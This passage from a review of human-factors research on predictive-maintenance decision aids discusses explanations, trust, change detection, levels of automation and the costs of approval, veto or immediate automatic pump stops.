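The word "necessarily" matters because the experiment could have missed a useful effect. Each of the 24 students saw only two wrong estimates per display, which gave 48 chances per display to reject one. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio for feature weights, calculated from the paper's figures, runs from 0.6 to 3.4, so the weights could have made students considerably worse at catching errors or more than tripled their odds of catching one. The result for confidence is also unclear, because the reported p-value of 0.66 does not match the test statistic beside it, which corresponds to about 0.06.

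The task may have limited how much the explanations could help, because the students had a complete method for finding the right answer from the sensor readings. Technicians rarely have such a method. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues also replaced the original model, which used 68 features, with a simpler one that used five for each component, and calculated the weights from engineering principles. They acknowledge that students might have benefited more without these restrictions. They did not measure situation awareness, so the results do not show whether anyone came to understand the hydraulic system better.

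### What a feature-importance chart leaves out

People may learn little about the machine even from a chart that helps them catch a faulty model. Suppose two programs score the wear of a pump's bearing from its vibration, V, and its temperature, T, both measured in standard deviations above normal. On Monday, V and T are both 3.

Program A: score = V = 3

Program B: score = 0.5V + 0.5T = 1.5 + 1.5 = 3

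Two programs give the same bearing the same score and raise the same warning, but program A's chart attributes the whole score to vibration, while program B's attributes half to temperature. The difference comes from the programs, not the bearing. This can easily happen when vibration and temperature rose together in the programs' training data, because either reading can then stand in for the other.

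The chart also does not distinguish causes from symptoms. A technician who sees "temperature: 50%" might conclude that heat is damaging the bearing and try to cool it, even though the bearing is hot because it is worn. The chart shows only the inputs the program uses. Neither program uses the 48 Hz peak, so neither chart has a bar for it, and the misalignment stays hidden.

Feature weights are more useful for checking the program. If most of the score came from the outdoor temperature, an experienced technician would have good reason to doubt the score, though a newcomer might not notice the problem.

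This partly reflects what researchers designed such explanations to do. In *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023) argue that most research on explainable AI aims either to build users' trust or to help developers debug a model. They also cite work in which data scientists over-trusted and misused model interpretation tools, so expertise in machine learning does not prevent misreadings.

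According to Pashami and colleagues, maintenance staff need help identifying which component has the problem, judging how serious it is and what will follow, choosing the best repair plan, and understanding why the problem occurred. They add that neither researchers nor practitioners agree on which explanations serve these purposes. Theirs is a position paper with examples from vehicles, metro trains, steel plants and wind farms, and it does not settle the question by experiment.

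An explanation is more likely to teach the technician about the pump if it refers to something the technician can observe. The aid could display Monday's spectrum over one from when the bearing was new, label the 86 Hz peak "outer ring" and leave the 48 Hz peak visible but unlabelled. The technician could then compare the diagnosis with the pump and might ask what the other peak means. No experiment described here has compared such a display with a feature-importance chart.

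### Risk and reliability in ship maintenance

Information about consequences can change people's decisions without adding to their knowledge of the machine. In *Trust in an autonomous agent for predictive maintenance*, Simon, Rauffet and colleagues (2022) asked participants to manage maintenance dates using a predictive-maintenance aid for ships. The aid proposed bringing a job forward or postponing it, and participants either accepted the proposal or kept the original date.

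The 39 participants were engineering students with an average age of 22, and they knew the aid was right about 90% of the time. The display gave information about the aid's reliability, the risks to equipment and logistics, or both. After each decision, participants rated their trust in the aid and the risk they perceived.

Simon and colleagues predicted that people would accept more proposals when shown reliability information, and fewer when shown risk information, alone or combined with reliability. In the preliminary results, people accepted fewer proposals with both displays that included risk information, as predicted. Simon, Rauffet and Guerin (2024), in *Effects of agent transparency and situation criticality upon human-autonomy trust*, report that people complied less when the aid showed projected consequences in highly critical situations.

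Simon and colleagues took the preliminary results as a sign that risk information does more than reliability information to create appropriate trust. Fewer acceptances do not establish this. Suppose the aid makes 100 proposals and 90 are correct. Someone who accepts them all makes 90 good decisions. A more cautious person who rejects 20 at random will make only 74 on average, by accepting 72 correct proposals and rejecting 2 wrong ones. Caution helps only if people reject mainly wrong proposals, so a more useful measure would be how well they distinguish correct proposals from wrong ones.

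The students also chose dates for jobs on equipment they could not inspect. A ship's engineer might respond to a risk warning by going to look at the part before deciding. The study is good evidence that the content of a display affects compliance, but it did not test whether participants understood the condition of the ship's machinery.

### Explained warnings on a press line

In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) had three press-line operators at a car manufacturer make maintenance decisions at a simulated control panel. The operators had experience with the actual equipment. The decision aid had learned from a month of data from a large hydraulic press, covering 14 variables such as piston pressure, oil temperature and vibration.

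Each operator dealt with four abnormal situations using two versions of the aid. One version showed only warnings and standard error codes. The other added likely causes, an indication of the aid's confidence and recommended corrective actions. Apak recorded response time and correct decisions, and used questionnaires to measure workload and trust.

According to Apak, the operators worked harder to interpret the unexplained warnings, and their trust fluctuated, so they sometimes followed the aid and sometimes hesitated. With explanations, their trust was steadier and their situation awareness higher. The paper gives no figures for these results and describes no measure of situation awareness. Apak calls the study exploratory and says it did not confirm the differences statistically.

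Both versions used the same four situations, so an operator could have recognised a fault the second time, and the paper does not report which version the operators used first. The explained version also recommended what to do, which counts as automated decision selection in the framework of Parasuraman and colleagues. The two versions therefore differed in their level of automation as well as in their explanations. If the operators did respond better, the recommendation alone could be the reason.

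Apak's abstract also states that people respond less well to unusual situations as automation increases. The experiment did not vary the amount of automation separately from the explanations, so it cannot support that claim. The paper is more useful for its observation that factory operators were sceptical of warnings that did not fit the normal running of the line, and spent time working out how to interpret them. A technician may likewise need an explanation that connects the warning with the day's work, such as a note that the press has just changed to a heavier die.

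### Showing what changed during an absence

Technicians seldom watch one machine all day, so they often need to know what happened while they were doing something else. In *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) studied this problem with a simulated dynamic positioning system, which holds a ship in place. They first interviewed two experienced operators, who said they detect developing failures largely by watching for changes in key values.

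The participants were 22 students with an average age of 22 and no experience of dynamic positioning. They monitored nine values, including wind strength, thruster power and the ship's distance from its target position. At the end of each scenario an alarm sounded, and they had to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the ship. They had learned rules for choosing a response based on the number of abnormal values, and could consult them throughout.

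Each student completed three scenarios in each of four conditions. In half the scenarios, another task took the student away from the display for about two minutes before the alarm. Half of these interrupted scenarios, and half of the uninterrupted ones, showed arrows beside values that had risen or fallen by more than a set amount within five seconds. The arrows stayed on the screen afterwards, so a student who had been away could see what had changed. The student still had to judge whether a change was abnormal and what to do about it.

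| Average result | No interruption, no arrows | No interruption, arrows | Interruption, no arrows | Interruption, arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 80% | 70% | 58% | 78% |
| Workload (scale of 0 to 150) | 50 | 53 | 79 | 67 |
| Self-rated awareness (scale of 0 to 100) | 64 | 64 | 59 | 65 |

After an interruption, students with arrows chose the correct response significantly more often than those without, and almost as often as students who had watched throughout. They also reported less workload and more awareness. Their correct responses took 23.9 seconds, compared with 26.4 for interrupted students without arrows, but this difference was significant only in a one-sided test for improvement. Students who had watched without interruption or arrows needed 14.6 seconds. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that the arrows helped people find the changes but did not help them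 remember what they had been doing before the interruption.

The awareness scores came from SART, and SART scores can rise because the work is easier. Workload alone does not explain the result, because self-rated understanding showed a similar pattern to the total score. Still, the number of correct responses is stronger evidence than the SART scores.

Without an interruption, the arrows did not help. Some students complained that the arrows were distracting, and van der Kleij and colleagues conclude that they increased workload. But workload rose only from 50 to 53, and the paper reports no direct test of that difference. (Van der Kleij and colleagues also write in their conclusion that the arrows raised workload after interruptions, which contradicts their results.) The drop in correct responses from 80% to 70% was not significant, though it would matter if it were real.

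The arrows describe the machine and its surroundings but do not explain the automation's behaviour, and they leave the diagnosis and the decision to the person. This makes the experiment some of the most relevant evidence for keeping machine behaviour visible, even though it used a simulated ship. However, two minutes is a short time to be away from a screen, and technicians often have no rules for working out the correct response from a set of changes.

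A maintenance version would need a longer time window, because the pump's vibration rose over six weeks and would never change enough in five seconds to trigger an arrow. The aid could compare today's readings with those from the technician's last visit, to reveal a sudden change over the weekend, and with those from when the pump was new, to reveal wear too slow to notice between visits. Neither comparison would reveal a misalignment that dates from installation.

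Van der Kleij and colleagues propose testing displays that offer such help only when the person needs it. On the pump's page, the list of changes could appear when a technician opens it after several days and disappear once they have read it. The readings should stay on the screen so that the technician can look for changes the list left out.

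## Choosing how much to automate in maintenance

A plant has to choose how much of the work to give the aid, whatever a display shows. The 2000 framework includes a procedure for making this choice.

### The framework as a design procedure

The designer proposes a level of automation for each stage and predicts how people will perform with it. Parasuraman (2000), in *Designing automation for human use*, lists four primary criteria: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill degradation (the loss of skills that people no longer use). The secondary criteria include the automation's reliability, the risks of its decisions and actions, and how easily it fits in with other systems. If a proposal does badly on any criterion, the designer changes a level and checks them all again.

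Suppose a designer starts with the shutdown aid for the cooling-water pump.

| Stage | First proposal | Likely problem | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Hide readings that the aid classes as normal | Awareness: the 48 Hz peak disappears | Highlight unusual readings and keep the rest |
| Information analysis | Name one fault | Complacency: technicians have little reason to check | Add the evidence and the rival causes |
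| Decision selection | Recommend one repair | Skill: technicians stop comparing repairs | List several repairs when the job can wait |
| Action implementation | Stop the pump at once | Risk: a false stop cuts off the cooling water | Estimate the costs before deciding |

Workload may be a reason not to make these revisions. A technician responsible for 100 pumps cannot study every spectrum, so the designer might show the full readings only for pumps with a warning. The technician would then miss slow changes in the other pumps. The criteria do not specify how much awareness to give up for a given reduction in workload, so the designer has to decide.

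The FAA design standard is stricter. It allows designers to automate a function only if doing so improves the system's performance without reducing people's involvement, situation awareness or performance. Read literally, the standard would rule out an automatic stop that saves the pump, because the operator would no longer be involved in stopping it.

Predicting the effects on people is the hardest step. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 1985 warning by Price that methods for dividing work between people and machines need large amounts of data on human performance, which did not exist and probably never would. They believe he has turned out to be right. A plant can partly make up for the missing data by testing a prototype with its own technicians, using a few faults that the aid gets wrong.

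### Matching human input to reliability

McDonnell, Balfe and colleagues offer a simpler guide in *Designing for Human-Centred Decision Support Systems in PHM*, a 2014 conference paper for the Prognostics and Health Management (PHM) Society. PHM covers detecting faults, diagnosing them and predicting failures. The paper proposes that people need less information from a system as it becomes more reliable. The idea is adapted from a scale that Billings developed at NASA to relate automation to pilots' involvement.

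| Reliability of the system | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | People monitor the machine and maintain it on a schedule or after failures |
| 70–80% | The system supplies detailed condition data alongside traditional maintenance |
| 80–90% | The system recommends an action and shows supporting information; a person decides |
| 90–99% | The system decides and a person confirms; supporting information is available on request |
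| Above 99% | The system sends instructions straight to the maintenance team |

In the 80–90% band, less reliable systems should also show alternative explanations. People should be able to reach the source data at every level, but the data can become "gradually more hidden" as reliability increases. In the top band, technicians may still do the repair, but a person no longer decides whether it is necessary.

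The 70% boundary has the most support. It comes from two 2007 reviews, by Wickens and Dixon and by Madhavan and Wiegmann. According to McDonnell and colleagues, the reviews found that performance gets so poor below about 70% reliability that people largely stop using the aid. Above that point the benefits grow with reliability, but this does not explain why the other boundaries are at 80%, 90% and 99%. McDonnell and colleagues call the relationship notional and the bands a guide, and recommend testing it in industrial case studies.

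### What an average reliability hides

If a group of pumps has a fault on 5 of every 1,000 machine-days, a program that never raises an alarm is right on the other 995. That makes it 99.5% reliable and puts it in the top band, although it detects no faults. Another program detects all five faults but raises a false alarm on 5% of the healthy days. It is far more useful, but it falls into a lower band because it is right on only about 95% of days.

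McDonnell and colleagues would not accept the silent program, because their definition of reliability requires few false or missed alarms. They also define reliability as the cumulative reliability of detection, diagnosis and prediction, but give no formula. If the designer multiplies the three, a system that is right 97% of the time in detection, 92% in diagnosis and 85% in prediction scores 76%. With that score, it would only supply condition data, even though its detection might be good enough to trigger a stop. A separate figure for each stage would avoid this and fit the 2000 framework better.

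Rare faults cause a similar problem within diagnosis. Suppose an aid correctly diagnoses all 990 common faults in a set of 1,000, but only 5 of the 10 rare ones. Its average accuracy is again 99.5%, even though it misdiagnoses half of the rare faults. Technicians are also likely to have the least experience with these faults.

Showing that a system belongs in the top band takes a lot of data. An aid would have to diagnose about 300 faults in a row correctly before a plant could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 1%. A plant with ten such faults a year would need 30 years, and by then it would probably have replaced both the pumps and the software. Pooling data from many plants would speed this up, if their machines and operating conditions were similar enough.

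Hiding more data as reliability rises may also make the remaining errors harder to catch. *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware and less likely to be able to take over as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable. If this applies to maintenance, technicians with the most reliable aid would need the most help when it fails, but the mapping gives them the least information by default.

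The mapping also leaves out how serious a mistake would be. An aid that is right 95% of the time may be good enough to schedule greasing but not to cut off a plant's cooling water. McDonnell and colleagues discuss the consequences of false and missed alarms elsewhere in the paper and acknowledge that different kinds of error may call for different ways of presenting information.

### Approve, veto or stop at once

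When a maintenance aid calculates that a pump's bearing is about to fail, it could wait for the operator's approval before stopping the pump (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), stop the pump unless the operator vetoes this within three minutes (level 6), or stop it at once and then inform the operator (level 7). Comparing the consequences of each kind of error can help a plant choose among these options.

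The figures here are illustrative. Over several years, the plant expects 100 stop signals, 60 real and 40 false. A false stop costs €5,000 in lost production. Each minute that a failing bearing keeps running adds €200 of damage, and a bearing that runs until it breaks costs €50,000.

With approval, the operator takes an average of 15 minutes to check the readings and respond. The operator correctly rejects 30 of the 40 false signals but also rejects 3 real ones. With the veto, the operator is often too busy to respond in time and vetoes only 12 false signals and 1 real one.

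| Expected cost | After approval | After a three-minute veto period | At once |
|---|---|---|---|
| False stops | 10 × €5,000 = €50,000 | 28 × €5,000 = €140,000 | 40 × €5,000 = €200,000 |
| Damage during the delay | 57 × 15 × €200 = €171,000 | 59 × 3 × €200 = €35,400 | €0 |
| Real faults wrongly rejected | 3 × €50,000 = €150,000 | 1 × €50,000 = €50,000 | €0 |
| Total | €371,000 | €225,400 | €200,000 |

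Stopping at once is cheapest if a false stop costs less than about €7,100. Above that, the veto is the best choice, until a false stop costs more than about €13,100, when approval is. If the damage develops more slowly, so that each minute of delay costs €20 instead of €200, the veto is slightly cheaper than the other options, at about €194,000.

The plant might save more by reducing the cost of a false stop than by changing the level of automation. If the aid starts the spare pump before it stops the first one, a false stop might cost only €1,000. Stopping at once would then cost €40,000 in total, compared with about €113,000 for the veto and €331,000 for approval. Requiring a second vibration sensor to agree could also reduce false signals, but it might delay or prevent some real ones.

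### What the sum leaves out

The table covers only the faults that the aid detects. Suppose ten others produce no stop signal, and people notice eight of them in time because they know how the pump normally sounds and behaves. The remaining two cost €100,000. As long as the arrangement does not affect what people notice, this amount is the same for all three arrangements and the table can leave it out.

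But if the aid stops the pump at once, operators may look at its readings less often. If they then notice only seven of the ten faults, the extra failure costs €50,000. That is about twice the €25,400 that stopping at once saves over the veto, so that one missed fault would reverse the ranking.

Operator skill could change the result in a similar way. An operator who must approve each stop judges 100 times whether a bearing is really failing, and sometimes learns the answer when a technician opens the pump. If the system stops the pump immediately, the operator gets no practice at this decision. This difference in practice will matter if a sensor fails and the plant has to run the pump without the aid for a month.

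Requiring approval does not guarantee that the operator gets practice, though. The figures in the table are based on an operator who checks each signal carefully. An operator who comes to approve everything after five minutes will let through all 40 false stops, which cost €200,000, and the delay will add €60,000 of damage. The €260,000 total is more than the plant would pay if the aid acted at once, and the operator learns little from clicking "yes".

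A plant can't tell from the aid's technical specification how the aid will affect people's awareness and skill. In some experiments, people took over less well after working with more automation, but licensed nuclear operators in a simulator became more aware as automation increased. A plant could collect its own evidence by recording who first noticed each fault the aid missed, and how. After a year or two, it could replace the assumed eight in ten with a rough estimate.

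### Changing the level during the work

The best level of automation may depend on the time of day. An operator at the screen can check a stop signal within a minute, while one out in the plant at night may not see it for half an hour. The aid could therefore wait for approval during the day and stop the pump immediately at night.

In adaptive automation, the system changes its own level of automation. For example, the software could switch to immediate stops when nobody has touched the control-room screens for ten minutes. In adaptable automation, a person changes the level. For example, an operator could select "stop at once" before leaving the room.

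The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed research on adaptive automation, consulted experts and visited a company designing such systems for nuclear plants. It found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also found limited evidence that adaptive automation helped operators recognise and recover from automation failures. These findings are encouraging, but they concern people's understanding of the automation rather than of the machine.

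Adaptive automation changes its own level, which can help an operator who is too busy to do it, but the operator may not notice that the division of work has changed. With adaptable automation, a person changes the level, so at least that person knows about it. But changing the level is another task, and people can forget to change it back.

Other people may not know about the change either. Suppose that at 5:50, an operator sets the aid to wait for approval because contractors are testing the pump. The shift changes at 6:00, and the next operator believes the aid still stops the pump automatically. At 6:20 the aid detects a failing bearing and requests approval, but the operator is at another machine and doesn't see the request for 40 minutes. At €200 a minute, the misunderstanding costs €8,000. A permanent label reading "waits for your approval", a note in the shift log and an automatic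 return to the normal setting after the test would each reduce this risk.

Designers can also draw the possible arrangements in advance. Van Tuijn and colleagues describe Team Design Patterns, diagrams that van Diggelen and colleagues developed to show how a team of people and automation divides tasks and control. One diagram could show the operator approving a stop during the day, and another the aid acting at night and notifying the technician. Designers might then notice that nobody is responsible for checking the spare pump at night.

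### Objections to designing by level

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues object to dividing work into parts and assigning each part to a person or a computer. They argue that in joint work, what each party does depends on what the other does, so designers should start with these dependencies. For the cooling-water pump, "analysis: computer, repair: human" leaves out that the aid must be told about a replaced sensor cable and that the technician needs the readings from before a stop. Their approach, called coactive design, requires that each party can observe, predict and influence what the other does.

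The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman raises another objection in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), arguing that Sheridan and Verplank's scale wrongly implies that more automation must mean less human control. He admits that his own publications repeated this idea. He proposes two separate scales, one for automation and one for human control, and recommends aiming high on both for complex and poorly understood tasks. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated but lets a surgeon make more precise cuts.

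The pump could also combine automation with human control. An operator could set the vibration limit, choose when automatic stops are allowed, override a stop and decide when to restart, even though the software stops the pump without approval. Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes only the moment when the software acts, so it leaves out the operator's control before and after.

Shneiderman accepts automation without human control in devices such as airbags and pacemakers, which have to act too quickly for anyone to intervene. He thinks such devices need very careful design, extensive testing and monitoring during use. He also favours interlocks, which prevent dangerous actions. On some aircraft, pilots can engage reverse thrust only once a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. In maintenance, an interlock could prevent anyone from starting a pump while its guard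 is open.

Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It depended on a single sensor, the user manual did not describe it, and pilots were not trained to override it. An automatic pump stop that relied on one accelerometer and was not mentioned in the operator's instructions would repeat these mistakes, though usually with less severe consequences. He supports his framework with examples like these rather than with an experiment comparing designs.

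These critics also disagree with each other. Johnson and colleagues treat the computer as a partner in joint work, while Shneiderman rejects the idea of computers as teammates and wants them to support people's activities. Both views could lead to the same display of recent readings for the pump, but they might differ on whether the aid should interrupt a technician to question a diagnosis, as a colleague would.

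Some practitioners have tried levels of automation and given them up. Jamieson and Skraaning cite an FAA report on airlines that had ranked cockpit automation in a strict hierarchy of levels. Pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many ways that have no single order, so several airlines dropped the fixed levels and let pilots choose a suitable combination. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, the speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. A show of hands at one workshop is weak evidence, but the airlines based their decision on operating experience.

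Jamieson and Skraaning also list questions that were not settled by levels of automation in their work on highly automated nuclear plants. One is whether people should deal with many separate programs or with one that represents them all. Another is whether one crew member should communicate with the automation or the whole crew should be able to follow the exchange. Similarly, a plant that lets "the person" veto an automatic pump stop has to decide whether that means the operator, the technician on call or both.

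The defence of levels depends partly on their purpose. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan, who helped to create them, has said they were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". Wickens offers his revised trade-off model as an answer to some of the doubts about using them in design. Shneiderman's claim that the four stages still point towards full automation seems unfair, because designers following the 2000 procedure are meant to reconsider a high level if it harms awareness or skill.

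Levels remain useful for describing the options. "After approval", "unless vetoed" and "at once" are three different designs, and comparing their costs would be hard without these distinctions. But the levels did not show which design was best, because that depended on the costs, how people responded to the signals and how their knowledge of the pump changed. A designer who uses levels still has to study the work.

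### Including what technicians know

In *Collaborating AI and human experts in the maintenance domain*, Illankoon and Tretten (2020) propose a way to bring technicians' knowledge into the design. They identify two gaps in earlier work on decision support: too little attention to what technicians know, and too little help for technicians in keeping the big picture in mind. Their distributed collaborative awareness model is meant to combine knowledge from people and software to reach a shared goal.

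The model draws on Stanton's account of distributed awareness and on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people solve a problem more easily when the format of the information suits the task. For example, a graph is better for checking whether vibration is rising, and a table is better for looking up the exact size of a replacement bearing. The model covers both explicit and implicit knowledge.

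Illankoon and Tretten apply the model to augmented reality, which adds digital information to a person's view of the real world, and recommend technical developments it would need for maintenance. On the cooling-water pump, a headset could display the vibration spectrum next to the bearing while the technician listens to it. If the technician could also record "crackling, stops when the valve is partly closed", the aid would gain information its sensors may not provide. But a bright marker on the bearing could distract the technician from the misaligned shafts, which is the kind of narrow focus the model is meant to prevent.

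The model helps designers ask who knows what and in what form they need that knowledge. It does not specify how much the aid should do, and because it is a theoretical proposal, it includes no measurements of whether technicians would notice more.

### When people reject the advice

A well-chosen level is of little use if people ignore the aid. Van Oudenhoven, Van de Calseyde and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0*, start from repeated findings that maintenance decision-makers often refuse to use advice from predictive systems. They reviewed research on how people accept such systems, developed ten propositions about behaviour and discussed these with six experts from universities and industry. From this they identified four factors that make acceptance more likely:

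- trust between the decision-maker and the model, or the people who made it
- control over the decision
- enough cognitive resources, such as time and attention
- a sensible allocation of decisions within the organisation

Six experts can judge whether a factor seems relevant, but they cannot show how large its effect is. The factors also influence each other. For example, a veto nominally gives the operator some control, but an operator handling five other alarms has no attention left to use it. Displaying more evidence could build trust but also take up more of that attention.

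A blood-bank experiment cited by McDonnell and colleagues suggests that control can improve decisions as well as acceptance. Staff always decided correctly when software presented them with several hypotheses about a blood type, but they were wrong in 33% to 63% of cases when the software did not let them critique its decisions. However, blood-bank staff have the test results in front of them, while a maintenance planner may have to send someone to the machine to check a hypothesis.

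Rejecting advice can also be reasonable. McDonnell and colleagues point out that people may know things the model does not include, such as an upcoming audit, a shortage of staff or the cost of stopping production that week. A plant that counts every rejected recommendation as a failure of trust could pressure people to ignore what they know. The plant would learn more by recording the reason for each rejection and checking later whether the advice was right.

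In *Behavioral Maintenance Management*, Van Oudenhoven plans experiments that vary the amount of human control and the wording of advice, first online and then, if possible, in companies. They are meant to measure decision quality as well as acceptance.

The research programme also includes interviews at a private company, where only planners plan the maintenance, and at a public one, where technicians can do so too. A planner may know more about production and spare parts, but a technician is more likely to have heard the pump running. If only the planner can accept or reject the aid's advice, the plant needs a way for the technician to tell the planner that the pump sounds different.
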